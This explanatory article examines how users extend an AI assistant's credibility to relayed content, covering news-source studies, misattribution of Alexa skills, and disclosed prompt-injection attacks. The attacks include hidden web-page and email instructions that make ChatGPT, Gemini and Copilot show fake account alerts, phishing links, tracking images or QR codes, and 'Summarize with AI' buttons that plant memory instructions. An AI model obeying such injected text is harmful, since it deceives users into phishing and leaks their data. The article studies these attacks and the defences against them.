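# How trust in an AI assistant's interface transfers to content it merely relays

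## Assistants, relayed text and the ways people judge a source

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Alexa pass along a great deal of relayed content, meaning text, links or images that someone other than the assistant or its maker wrote or supplied. Examples include a passage from a web page, a news agency's report and the output of another company's app. Whether people extend the assistant's credibility to this content is an empirical question, and researchers studying news, web browsers and safety warnings were working on versions of it long before chatbots became common.

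Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page about car tyres. The page was written by a tyre shop owner, who claims that experts recommend new tyres every four years. The summary includes the sentence "Experts recommend replacing tyres every four years." This is accurate as a summary, since the claim is on the page. But the sentence appears in the same typeface and tone as the rest of the answer, and the reader can't tell whether it comes from the model's general training, several independent pages, or one person who sells tyres.

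### Forms of relaying

Assistants relay other people's material in at least six ways. Quoting keeps the author's words, usually with quotation marks and a name. Summarising keeps the claim but drops the wording, including most of what might have shown a reader that the text came from a shop. Citing attaches a name or a link to a claim so that readers can check the source. Rendering is the step in which software turns a model's output into the formatted text, links and images on the screen. If the model copied a link from the tyre shop's page, rendering would make that link clickable inside the assistant's own window. An assistant can also run a third party's app, which presents another company's text in the assistant's window or voice. Finally, the company behind the assistant can host something a user made, such as a saved chat, on its own domain, where strangers may come across it.

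Kinds of relayed content differ mainly in how much they tell the reader about the source. A quotation with a name identifies its source, but a summary doesn't unless the model adds it. With apps and hosted pages, the assistant may have supplied only the interface around the content. A page's author can also try to influence what the assistant shows by placing text in the page for the AI system to treat as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

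Records of real conversations suggest that assistants' answers often don't say where their information came from. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, taken from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of these, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of those answers, 31.9% contained wording that invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority, and 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Answers with authority wording were barely more likely than others to include a web address (the correlation was 0.03). A human reviewer agreed with only about two thirds of the authority wording that the software had flagged in a small sample, which would reduce the 31.9% to roughly 21%, still about 16 times the share with web addresses. The released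 records may also lack links that users saw on their screens.

Attribution seems to matter to readers, at least in news. In Sundar's experiment, *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories*, forty-eight people read three online stories with quotations and three without. They rated the stories with quotations higher in credibility and quality than identical stories without them, but liked them no better. The experiment did not test whether a vague attribution such as "experts recommend" has the same effect.

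### Three separate outcomes

When people ask whether users "trust" relayed text, they often run together three things that need separate evidence.

One is who the reader thinks produced the content. Misattribution is believing that the assistant or its maker produced content that a third party supplied. For example, a reader who thinks ChatGPT worked out the four-year rule itself has misattributed it. Researchers can measure misattribution fairly directly by asking people who wrote what they read.

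Credibility transfer is believing content more because of who relays it, whether or not the reader knows its origin. A reader may know that a tyre shop wrote a sentence and still believe it more because an assistant picked it out, much as people assume that an editor has looked over a guest column. To measure transfer, a researcher has to show one group the sentence on the shop's page and another group the same sentence in the assistant's answer, then compare how much each group believes it. Surveys of average trust in AI search do not measure transfer, because a person could trust assistants a good deal and trust the shop just as much.

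The reader may then act, for example by buying the tyres, following the link, installing a program or asking for a source. Harm depends mostly on what the reader does, which is only loosely tied to what they believe. People believe many things about car maintenance that they never act on, and they sometimes install software they have doubts about because they need to get a job done.

Two recent studies give some reason to separate people's judgments about a source from their belief in its content. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants read AI-generated dialogues, some scientifically accurate and some pseudoscientific, and judged whether an AI had produced them. The mean credibility rating was 4.11 among those who recognised the AI, 4.18 among those who credited a human and 4.10 among those who were unsure, so beliefs about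 authorship made no visible difference to belief in the content. Participants formed those beliefs themselves, so the study doesn't cleanly test the effect of a label. Judging whether text came from a human or an AI is also not quite the same as judging whether it came from an assistant or a tyre shop. Still, the result counts against inferring belief in the content from judgments about its source.

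*Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) describes a coding study in which experimenters told 50 participants that the feedback on their work came from a human teaching assistant. Of these, 23 (46%) did not believe it. They then behaved differently from the participants who did, although the two groups had looked similar beforehand in coding experience, use of AI tools and opinion of AI. Comparing participants only by the label they were shown would not have revealed this difference.

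Transcripts have the opposite limitation, because they record behaviour and very little else. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to and otherwise carried on. The transcripts cannot show who those users thought they were hearing from, or whether those who carried on had looked the claim up elsewhere. A voice app or a shared chat might well produce one of the three effects without the others, so evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the others.

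### Proximate and distal sources

Research on online news has a vocabulary for this. The proximate source is the one that delivers a message to the reader, and the distal source is the one further back, where the message came from. In the tyre example the assistant is proximate and the shop is distal. (If the shop copied its rule from a manufacturer's leaflet, the manufacturer is more distal still.)

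Sundar and Nass (2001), in *Conceptualizing sources in online news*, gave 48 people the same six news stories through an online service and varied only who had supposedly selected them: news editors, the computer terminal, other users of the service, or the reader, who went through a sham selection task. Perceptions of the stories differed significantly between the four groups. The experiment was small, with about a dozen people in each group, but it suggests that readers respond to whoever appears to have picked a story and will accept a machine in that role.

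Kang, Bae and colleagues (2011), in *Source cues in online news*, compared the two kinds of source. Their 231 participants read news under two banners, one for the portal that delivered the story and one for the outlet that wrote it. The portal was either Google News or the less credible Drudge Report, and the outlet was either the New York Times or the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. A third factor, involvement (roughly how much the reader cared about the story), brought the number of groups to eight. Highly involved readers took both sources into account, while readers with low involvement relied mainly on the proximate source, the portal.

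*Online news portals get credibility boost from trusted sources* (2012), an account from the researchers' university, reports that participants thought better of a portal when it carried a trustworthy outlet and worse of it when it carried an untrustworthy one, but that a respectable portal did not improve a disreputable outlet's reputation. This last finding concerns the outlet's reputation, not whether readers believe a particular story. A reader can distrust the National Enquirer and still, in a hurry, believe one of its stories because it appeared on Google News. If assistants work the same way, relaying good sources would improve an assistant's reputation, and careless readers would then trust whatever it relays next.

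The best-known experiment on people who share news is *Who Shared It?* (Sterrett, Malato and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 1,489 American adults in late 2016. Respondents first rated how much they trusted eight public figures on health, including Oprah Winfrey, the television doctor Dr. Oz and the US surgeon general. They then all saw the same article about diabetes in a mock Facebook post, shared by one of these figures. The researchers randomly assigned half of the respondents a sharer they had rated trustworthy and half a sharer they had rated untrustworthy. Separately, half saw the article attributed to the Associated Press (AP), a large news agency, and half saw it attributed to DailyNewsReview.com, an outlet the researchers had made up.

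Mean trust in the article, on a scale from 1 to 5, came out as follows.

| | Associated Press | Invented outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sharer | 3.48 | 3.38 |
| Distrusted sharer | 3.15 | 3.08 |

Changing the sharer moved trust by about 0.3 points, while replacing a real news agency with a fictitious one moved it by 0.1 or less. The American Press Institute, which funded the survey, pointed out that people put more trust in an unknown outlet's article from a sharer they trusted than in a reputable outlet's article from a sharer they did not. None of these effects is large. The sharer explained about 4% of the variation in trust that the other factors did not explain, and the outlet explained less than 1%. The trust scale was also fairly broad and included an item on whether the article was entertaining.

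About half of the readers could recall who had shared the post, but only about two in ten could recall the outlet, the distal source, according to Aleteia (2017), a Catholic news site. People also seem to misjudge their own habits. In an earlier survey of American Facebook users, described by VOA Learning English, two thirds said that their trust in the news source had an important effect on whether they believed a story, and only 48% said the same of the person sharing it. Asking users what they pay attention to would therefore be a poor way to settle the question for assistants.

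In experiments with ordinary friends instead of celebrities, by contrast, the news outlet mostly affected credibility more than the friend did. Oeldorf-Hirsch and DeVoss (2019), in *Who Posted That Story?*, showed 233 American students a story that seemed to come from one of their Facebook friends. The outlet directly affected how credible they found the story, but the closeness of the friend did not. In Tandoc's (2019) *Tell Me Who Your Sources Are*, participants rated their friend as more credible than a news organisation. They still rated articles as more credible when the organisation posted them, but only when their motivation was high. *News Credibility on Facebook* (Slavík, Lacko and Macek, 2025) reports the closest counterpart to the celebrity study, in which 702 Czech students saw posts from outlets and friends they had named themselves. Trust in the outlet had a small effect (3.32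 against 3.06 on a five-point scale) and trust in the friend had none. However, only 44 participants saw a post from a friend they trusted little, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Slavík and colleagues suspect that the celebrities worked as opinion leaders, people whom others look to on a subject, which school friends generally are not. People go to assistants for information, so assistants are more like Google News or a television doctor than a school friend. If Slavík and colleagues are right, that resemblance would favour credibility transfer, though this is an argument from analogy.

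The original source can also matter a great deal when it has a strong name. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages, some labelled BBC News and some with no source. The label raised credibility, and responses to false messages that carried it were statistically indistinguishable from responses to true ones. Naming the source therefore helps only if the name is accurate, which is hard for someone reading a relayed message to check.

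For assistants, these studies support only the fairly weak conclusion that readers do not reliably trace a message to its origin and that whoever delivers it can shift their belief, by an amount that depends on the deliverer and on how much the reader cares. We can learn almost nothing about misattribution from the experiments, because participants could see the outlet's name and had little reason to think that Oprah Winfrey had written the article. The experiments also used portals and people that pass on whole articles, whereas an assistant rewrites an article, may blend it with other pages, and often omits the distal source. The less involved readers in the portal experiment neglected a visible New York Times banner, but the reader of the tyre summary is not shown a banner at all. The proximate source might have more influence in that situation, but none of these studies tested this. It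 is also unclear how involved an assistant's users are, since someone who asks for a summary cares enough about the subject to ask but has chosen not to read the page.

### From noticing to acting

If readers rely on the proximate source, the obvious remedy is to show them the distal one. A provenance cue is anything in an interface that shows the user where content came from or whose interests it serves, such as a site's name beside a sentence or a "sponsored" label. A cue helps only if the user notices it, understands it, judges it relevant to what they are doing, and acts on it.

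This way of thinking comes from research on safety warnings. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, traced a warning from catching a worker's attention through comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, and motivation to compliance. The process can stop at any stage. Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted the model to computer security and added two failures that matter for assistants. The user may be unable to do what the message asks, and an attacker may block or fake the message. Failure at the first stage is common. Cranor cites user studies in which some people had never noticed the lock icon in their web browser, and an eye-tracking study in which most did not look for it. Cranor also cautions that people do not follow the steps in strict order,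 but skip some and repeat others. The four-step version is cruder still, because it combines beliefs and motivation under "judged relevant".

A short calculation with invented numbers, purely as an illustration, shows why the steps matter. Suppose an assistant marks the tyre sentence with the words "from a retailer's website". Of all users, 60% notice the label. Half of those understand what it implies, half of those who understand it think it relevant, and half of those who think it relevant do something differently, such as checking another site. The share of users who change what they do is

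0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

Sixty percent of users noticed the label, and 12.5% of those checked another site, which comes to 7.5% of all users. If a designer made the label impossible to miss, that result would rise to 12.5%, so a gain of 40 percentage points in noticing would add only 5 points in checking. Multiplying the figures works only because each is a share of the people who got through the previous step. If some of the 7.5% would have checked another site anyway, the label's own effect is smaller still.

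How to fix a cue also depends on where it fails. The 23 participants who rejected the teaching-assistant label had evidently seen it and known what it meant, so larger type would not have helped. A phrase like "experts recommend", with no name or link, fails at the last step. Even a reader who notices it, understands it and thinks it matters has nothing to click on, and can only ask the assistant where the claim came from.

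## Third-party skills that speak in Alexa's voice

People who talk to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, often don't hear the name of the source, whereas readers in the portal experiments could see the news outlet's name. Since 2015, outside developers have been able to build voice apps for Alexa, which Amazon calls skills. Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy by Voice*, put the number at more than 100,000, most of them from third parties. Skills are a good place to look for misattribution because Alexa speaks words that an outside company wrote.

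### How a skill works

Suppose someone asks Alexa to open a trip-planning skill. Amazon's servers turn the speech into text, work out which action the user wants, and pick out details such as the destination and date. They send these details to the developer's server, which returns a reply for Alexa to read aloud. The skill then keeps control of the conversation until the user leaves it, for example by saying "quit". Amazon vets skills before publishing them but does not review the code on the developer's server, and the developer can change that code afterwards.

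Users hear little to indicate that Alexa has handed the conversation to a third-party skill. In 2018 nearly all of the 33,000 American skills used Alexa's own voice, according to *Amazon Polly for Alexa Skills* (2018), a trade press article. Google, by contrast, reserved its assistant's voice for itself and gave developers four others, so the assistant worked like a telephone operator putting callers through to someone else. The light on Amazon's Echo speakers flashes blue while a skill is running, but it also flashes blue during some of Alexa's own functions. Users can also open a skill by accident, because Alexa searches ordinary requests for words that match a skill's name.

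### What listeners took for Amazon

Major, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, surveyed 237 people in spring 2019. The participants were 103 students at an American university and 134 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. About half (122) owned an Alexa device. Before the researchers explained anything, 62.4% of participants agreed that Amazon programs everything Alexa says. Participants also watched a video in which a user gives his name to a bedtime-story skill that the researchers had built. When asked who would now know the name, 41.4% answered that only Amazon would. When participants explained their answers, only a quarter showed they understood that the developer could receive the name directly.

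The researchers then explained the difference between Alexa's built-in ("native") functions and third-party skills, and excluded people who failed attention and comprehension checks. The remaining participants watched five more videos and judged whether each showed a native function or a skill. Almost 80% correctly identified the skill for the television quiz *Jeopardy*, which opens in the voice of the show's host. Only 33.3% identified an ordinary skill from Amazon's store that gave baseball scores. Just 3.0% identified a skill that offered to switch on parental controls, but the researchers had built it to imitate a system function, so the low figure mostly shows how easy such functions are to imitate.

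Only one of the five videos, a joke told by Alexa itself, tested the opposite mistake of taking a native function for a skill. Most participants correctly called the joke native. Because the other four videos showed skills, someone who always answered "native" would get only the joke right and would seem badly confused about skills. The *Jeopardy* result suggests that most participants were not answering this way, but a more even mix of skills and native functions would have measured the two errors better.

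Participants also heard five system messages, three of them fakes written by the researchers. One fake was a report that the device had lost its Wi-Fi connection, with an instruction to hold down a button, which would have started a hard reset. It fooled 88.6% of participants. Apart from vague answers, the students' reasons for believing it were mostly that the message made sense for Alexa or sounded real. Some students were wrongly sure they had heard it before.

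A message's voice and whether it makes sense don't reliably show whether it comes from Alexa or a skill. A skill can use the same voice as a real system message, and judging whether a message makes sense requires knowing what Alexa can do. Most participants didn't know this. For example, 90.7% thought they could mute the device by voice and 79.3% thought they could check its Wi-Fi connection that way, but Alexa could do neither at the time.

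### Whether experience makes it worse

Forty-one participants had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day. Surprisingly, only 22.0% of these frequent owners recognised the baseball skill, compared with 33.3% of all participants, and 56.1% thought that only Amazon would learn the name in the bedtime-story video. Major and colleagues concluded that people with more experience of Alexa are more likely to mistake a skill for a native function.

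Responses to another of their videos complicate this. In it, someone added a rubber ball to an Amazon shopping cart, and "only Amazon" was the correct answer to the question of who would know. The table uses the published percentages to show the share of frequent owners, and of everyone else, who gave that answer.

| Video | Frequent owners (41) | Everyone else (196) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon shopping cart (correct) | 66% | 43% |
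| Third-party bedtime story (incorrect) | 56% | 38% |

Frequent owners were more likely to answer "only Amazon" in both cases, which made them more accurate about the cart and less accurate about the story. If anything, they told the two apart slightly better than other people did, with a gap of 10 percentage points compared with 5. Experience therefore seems to be associated with a stronger assumption that Amazon is behind everything, rather than a weaker ability to recognize skills.

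Regular use could produce that assumption, because an owner hears the same voice many times a day and nothing in the conversation corrects a wrong guess about who wrote the words. Sabir and colleagues interviewed 21 Alexa users, one of whom discovered only when she checked her app that the "brown noise" she played was a skill. But the assumption could also lead to regular use, since people who believe that only Amazon is listening may be more comfortable using the device all day.

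The difference between frequent owners and other participants may instead reflect a difference between Mechanical Turk workers and students. The researchers did not ask the students how often they used Alexa, so all 41 frequent owners were workers, while students made up just over half of everyone else. About 40% of the students were studying engineering or a related field, and may have known more about how software companies work. On whether Amazon programs everything Alexa says, the evidence for a difference between students and workers (p = 0.00002) was stronger than the evidence for a difference by frequency of use (p = 0.0005). The paper at one point treats these small p-values as showing that answers did not depend on the group, when they are evidence that answers did. On every other question, including those about the baseball skill and the bedtime story, the differences between groups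 were not statistically significant.

A better test would have compared frequent and occasional owners among the Mechanical Turk workers alone. The survey gives good reason to doubt that using Alexa teaches people who is behind it, but only weak reason to think that using it misleads them further.

### Which indicators users noticed and understood

Later studies of people who already used Alexa found similar confusion. In *Hey Alexa, Who Am I Talking to?*, active users listened to and interacted with real skills through the official Alexa app, which is closer to normal use than watching videos of someone else using it. Most assumed that Amazon had developed the third-party skills. They also could not tell which skills would open automatically through the voice interface.

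*Do Users Really Know Alexa?* (Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues, 2023) studied the notices meant to prevent this. The researchers surveyed 124 American Alexa users in 2020. In a separate experiment, they recruited 41 users to install and try real skills, then interviewed them and got 28 valid answers for each type of notice.

A skill can obtain personal data in three ways. It can request a permission, such as access to the address stored in the user's Amazon account, which shows the user a prompt on a screen. It can ask the user to link an account with another company, which opens that company's log-in page. Or it can ask a question aloud, in which case the only notice is a link marked "Dynamic Content" on the skill's page in Amazon's store.

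| Route to the data | Noticed the notice | Understood it | Who they thought was asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 42% looked at the prompt, 9% read the descriptions | 44% correct on permissions specific to Alexa | 71% Amazon or Alexa, nobody the third-party skill |
| Account linking | 64% noticed the log-in page warning | 29% to 89%, depending on the company's page | 93.5% Amazon or Alexa |
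| Spoken question | Nobody | 17%, after the researchers showed it to them | No comparable question |

The log-in pages worked best, though their design mattered a good deal. Of the 36 people shown Amazon's own page, 32 understood the warning, compared with 11 of the 38 shown the page of Best Buy, an electronics retailer. In the experiment, 83.3% of the people who linked an Amazon or Twitter account checked the log-in warning, but only 20% of those who linked Strava did. The page for Strava, an exercise app, didn't list the data it would share or ask for consent.

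However, people could understand what data a skill would get without realising who would get it. Most respondents understood the warnings on the clearer log-in pages, yet 100 of the 107 who had used account linking thought that Amazon or Alexa had asked for the link. One participant in the experiment reasoned that the request must have come from Amazon because Amazon sells the Echo and runs the website where the skill is enabled. A skill's store page shows the developer's name, as in "by GasBuddy". Most respondents had probably visited such a page, since the survey excluded people who installed skills only by voice.

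People did somewhat better when the experience was fresh. In the experiment, 9 of the 28 participants who had just linked an account correctly answered that the third party had gained access to their data. In the survey, at most 7 of 107 named anyone other than Amazon or Alexa. The two groups answered slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough, but forgetting may explain some of the misattribution in the survey.

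Hardly anyone acted on the notices. Six of the 124 survey respondents remembered ever deciding against installing a skill, and permissions had influenced only three of them. In the experiment, only two people refused a skill, and both refused Wiffy, which stores Wi-Fi passwords. Zhang and colleagues attribute these refusals to factors other than the notices. One of the two was uncomfortable giving Wi-Fi details to an app they knew little about.

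### Belief and disclosure

All of this is direct evidence of misattribution, but there is much less evidence that misattribution makes people believe a skill more or share more information with it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that users' trust in Amazon is "falsely transferred" to skills. More than two thirds of the people they surveyed considered third-party skills safe because they mistook the skills for Amazon's or Alexa's own. This is plausible, but it relies on people's own explanations of why they trusted the skills. The researchers did not test whether people who knew who had made a skill trusted it less than people who did not know.

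In a survey of 1,314 voice assistant users, *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2022) found that perceptions of trust, privacy and security differed between online functions from the assistant's maker and those from other developers. If users draw this distinction when they know who made a function, hiding the developer could change how far they trust a skill. But explanations meant to address concerns about trust made those concerns worse, so a clearer label might reduce trust in harmless skills as well as harmful ones.

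There is more argument than experimental evidence about whether people believe a skill more when they think it came from Amazon. In *Misinformation in Third-party Voice Applications*, Bispham, Sattar and colleagues (2023) suggest that misleading health information may seem more credible to such users. They did not test this, but they searched 1,612 Alexa and Google Assistant apps related to "facts" for false or misleading content. They found 17 cases, including four apps that gave the average Indian meal as 100 calories and two skills that listed chickenpox as an eradicated disease. Seven of the eight Alexa skills among these cases had opened when the researchers' software asked for a different skill, so a user could choose a skill carefully and still be wrong about who developed the one they heard.

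Bispham and colleagues also describe two experiments by Sharevski and colleagues in which a malicious skill reworded information before Alexa read it out. One used news and the other used facts about COVID-19 vaccines. The rewording influenced listeners, at least for some of the vaccine information, which shows that a third party can affect what people think by speaking through Alexa. The same rewording might have worked equally well on a web page, so the experiments don't show that Alexa's voice added to the effect.

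Evidence on disclosure is even weaker. Major and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether participants would have followed the fake instructions, and believing that only Amazon will learn a child's name doesn't show that someone would give it. The opportunity for harm is real, though. Sabir and colleagues cite an analysis of 65,000 skills in which 21.7% showed suspicious data collection, requesting data that their function did not justify. Of those requests, 18.6% were spoken during the conversation.

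A fairly simple experiment would answer much of this. Researchers could have a skill use Alexa's voice to read a health claim or ask for the user's phone number, with and without first announcing the developer's name, and compare how often people believe the claim or share their number.

### Different voices and spoken notices

Major and colleagues recommend giving skills a different voice, playing a chime when a skill takes over, or announcing the developer's name before a skill runs for the first time. They point to the *Jeopardy* video as a sign that a change of voice helps. The voice may well have helped, but *Jeopardy* is also a famous television programme that few people would credit to Amazon, so the brand may have helped instead, or as well. *Hey Alexa, Who Am I Talking to?* went further and evaluated several voice-based indicators of a skill's type, concluding that users would benefit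 from them.

People also have to be willing to accept a different voice. Sabir and colleagues tested spoken notices for a to-do list skill that asks for personal information. Each notice lasted about ten seconds. It opened with a tone, named the skill, and explained that the information would go to the skill's third-party developers. After watching videos of the skill with and without notices, 160 people rated how much they would like Alexa to adopt each version. They preferred notices in Alexa's usual voice to those in a different voice, and they preferred to hear the notice before the request rather than after it. The best-liked version scored 4.03 out of 5 when the skill had a good reason to ask for the information.

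Although these ratings appear to count against a separate voice, they don't test the proposal from Major and colleagues, in which Alexa keeps its own voice and the outside developer gets another. In the videos, the second voice delivered only the warning, while the skill itself went on speaking as Alexa. Some of the people Sabir and colleagues interviewed themselves suggested giving developers a different voice, and one called it a very natural way to show that someone else was speaking. The ratings also measure what people like, and people may like a notice that doesn't change what they disclose. Several interviewees worried that frequent warnings would become a nuisance or that people would start to ignore them, a problem known as habituation.

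Google's separate voices might have provided a real-world comparison, but Google stopped supporting third-party voice apps in 2023. After Zhang and colleagues reported their results to Amazon, the company stopped switching on skill permissions by default and added more detail to the account-linking log-in page about the data users would share. Both changes affect what users see on a screen while setting up a skill. Sabir and colleagues used a version with no notice to represent Alexa's current approach to spoken requests for personal data.

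Text chatbots that run other companies' apps can more easily show users who made each app, because the developer's name can stay on the screen beside the app's output. The Alexa results are a reason to test such labels before relying on them, since most users thought Amazon was asking for their data even though skills' store pages named the developer. A name beside the app's answer, repeated when the app asks for personal information, would at least be visible when the user decides whether to share it.

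## Web page text that appears inside ChatGPT's answers

To speak through Alexa, a company must publish a skill, which Amazon vets first. It can be easier to get text into ChatGPT's answers, because users ask ChatGPT to summarise all sorts of web pages, including some written to mislead. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, describes tests in which text from a summarised page appeared in ChatGPT's answer as though ChatGPT had written it.

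The researchers added text to a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They opened the page in Firefox and used a menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the project properly, then added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to click. The researchers had written the notice and chosen where the link led. They got the same result with an ordinary web page they hosted themselves, so the problem wasn't specific to GitHub. Permiso doesn't blame Firefox, since the browser only passes the page to ChatGPT.

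People usually worry about prompt injections that make an AI agent do something harmful, such as the email in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) that gets an agent to send the user's bank statements to an attacker. In Permiso's tests, the prompt injection got ChatGPT to do little more than write a summary. The attacker used the summary to address the user, who would have had to act on it for the attack to succeed.

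### What appeared on the screen

The links in the answers were clickable, and nothing showed that they came from the summarised page. ChatGPT also displayed images that the page's author had chosen. Loading an image from someone else's server reveals the user's IP address, browser type and the time the answer appeared. An attacker could therefore learn that somebody had summarised their page even if that person clicked on nothing. Andi Ahmeti, the researcher behind the disclosure, said in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that the most unexpected finding was how little the user had to do.

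One of the images was a QR code, which bypasses the protections a user has on a computer. There, the user can hover over a link to see where it leads, security software can block known bad addresses, and a password manager may warn that a site isn't the one it claims to be. The user scans a QR code with a phone instead, and often can't see the address until afterwards.

The account notice depends on misattribution, since it works only if the reader thinks OpenAI sent it. Another test produced a link under the heading "Additional Resources", which could work even on a reader who knew the link came from the web page. That reader might click because ChatGPT seemed to have chosen the link, which would be credibility transfer.

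The notice is also more plausible because it appears in ChatGPT's own window, where a warning about someone's ChatGPT account looks normal, than it would be at the bottom of a programmer's project page, where it would look odd. The fake Wi-Fi message in the Alexa survey had much the same advantage.

### How the origin gets lost

Ahmeti argues that rendering is mainly at fault. When ChatGPT summarises a page, the software initially has a record of which text came from that page. The model processes this text along with the user's request and produces a single stream of new text. Links and images in it are written in Markdown, a simple notation that uses punctuation around an address to mark it as a link or an image. A link the model copied from the page looks the same in Markdown as one it supplied itself, and the renderer makes both clickable.

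Ahmeti therefore considers it a "trust boundary problem" and not fundamentally a problem with the model. That seems to understate the model's role a little, since the fake notice would not have appeared if the model had ignored the instructions on the page. But nobody can yet rely on models to ignore such instructions every time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack, reported to the company in 2025, that worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. OpenAI adds that filters don't usually catch well-developed attacks, because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie.

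The more persuasive part of Ahmeti's argument is that a rule in the renderer, such as never loading images from a summarised page, would work even when an attack had manipulated the model.

### The same trick in email summaries

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) had already described this kind of text in an email, which contained instructions in white on a white background. The recipient couldn't see them, but Google's Gemini could read them, and its summary of the email ended with a warning that seemed to come from Google and gave a phone number to call. The attack needed no links or images.

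In March 2026, Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* reported similar results for Microsoft Copilot, though they varied with where the user asked for the summary. The "Summarize" button in Outlook sometimes detected the suspicious text and refused. The Copilot chat pane beside the inbox was usually more cautious, while Copilot in Teams, the workplace chat program, was the most likely to add the attacker's text. Users have little reason to expect the same assistant to be safer in one window than in another. In some tests, Copilot also put details from recent Teams conversations into the attacker's link, so a user who clicked it could have sent those details to the attacker.

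Microsoft received the report on 23 January, reproduced the problem by 28 January and finished releasing patches on 11 March. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its email security product, would detect prompt injection in emails and quarantine the clearest cases. This would be on by default for customers on some plans. The approach suits email because an employer's security software can inspect a message before anyone reads it, whereas a web page may not be checked before someone visits it.

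### Buttons that influence later answers

An outsider can also influence what an assistant recommends weeks later. Some websites have "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the user's assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some of these requests also included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Its researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

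The tyre shop could put a button like this on its page. A user who clicked it would get an honest summary, and the assistant might also save a note that the shop is an authority on tyres. If the user later asked when to replace their tyres, the assistant might favour the shop's advice without looking at its page that day.

Here the origin is lost even earlier than in ChatGPhish. The instruction arrives in what looks like the user's own request, so the assistant may store it as the user's preference. Labelling links from web pages would not reveal this, though showing which saved memory influenced the answer might. Users can usually view and delete saved memories, but few will think to look unless they already suspect something.

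Microsoft counted attempts. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but it does not say how many recommendations changed or whether anyone bought something as a result.

### OpenAI's response

Permiso reported the ChatGPT problem on 29 April 2026 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The next day, OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, with screenshots and clearer steps. That report was first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an issue someone else had already reported. On 7 May, Permiso asked to discuss the impact further, and it published its findings on 29 May.

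Permiso's timeline ends without a fix, and OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it has since changed how ChatGPT displays such answers. The "duplicate" status means only that OpenAI had already heard about the issue. The Hacker News (2026) covered the disclosure without reporting any response from OpenAI. It also mentions a related flaw in BrowserOS, an AI-powered browser, where a page's hidden instructions could produce a summary that tricked users into approving an authorisation step. BrowserOS's developers have patched that flaw.

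The report may have fared badly because it described an unusual kind of harm. OpenAI says it rewards prompt injection research that shows a realistic way to expose users' data. The tracking images expose some data, but a fake account alert exposes none until the user acts on it.

OpenAI's published defences have a similar emphasis. OpenAI analyses attacks by looking for a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a stranger. This works well when the AI agent takes the dangerous step. With a fake alert, the reader takes that step, perhaps on another device, where OpenAI has no control over it.

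OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, it checks whether OpenAI's web crawler has already seen that exact address on the public web. If so, the address probably doesn't contain anything private from the conversation. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries a different site or shows the user a dialog headed "Check this link is safe". OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that a site won't try to manipulate the user, so a scam page with a public address could pass.

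It's not clear why Permiso's images loaded despite this check. The crawler may already have seen their addresses, or the check may not have covered summaries requested through Firefox. When OpenAI introduced an early version of the check in December 2023, it left it out of some products, including its Mac and iPhone apps, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog. Microsoft had chosen a blunter solution in May 2023, when it generally stopped its Bing Chat assistant from loading images.

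OpenAI has also introduced risk labels, but these describe product features and don't show which sentences in an answer came from a stranger's web page. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a settings screen where programmers can let Codex, the company's coding assistant, use the internet, with a label warning that this access brings risks.

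Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that turns off live web access and images in answers, among other things. It became available to personal accounts in June 2026, a few days after Permiso's disclosure, though OpenAI had announced in February that it would. Turning off images should stop the QR codes and the tracking. A fake alert made only of text might still get through, for example from a stored copy of a page. OpenAI said when it launched the setting that most users don't need it.

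Everyone else has to rely partly on their own judgment. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* acknowledges that third parties can lie to ChatGPT or insert malicious instructions, and advises users to check which website a link leads to and whether they trust it. The advice is sensible, but it assumes users have some reason to be suspicious of a link ChatGPT has just given them.

### Making the display depend on origin

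Ahmeti proposes that the software track the source of content all the way to the screen and treat the content according to that source. The table compares these proposals with the closest defences OpenAI has described.

| Item in the answer | Ahmeti's proposal | OpenAI's closest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Link from a summarised page | Display it differently from the assistant's own links | Ask the user to approve some links |
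| Image from a summarised page | Don't load it automatically | Load it automatically only if the address is already public; no images in Lockdown Mode |
| QR code | Treat it as a link | Same as for other images |
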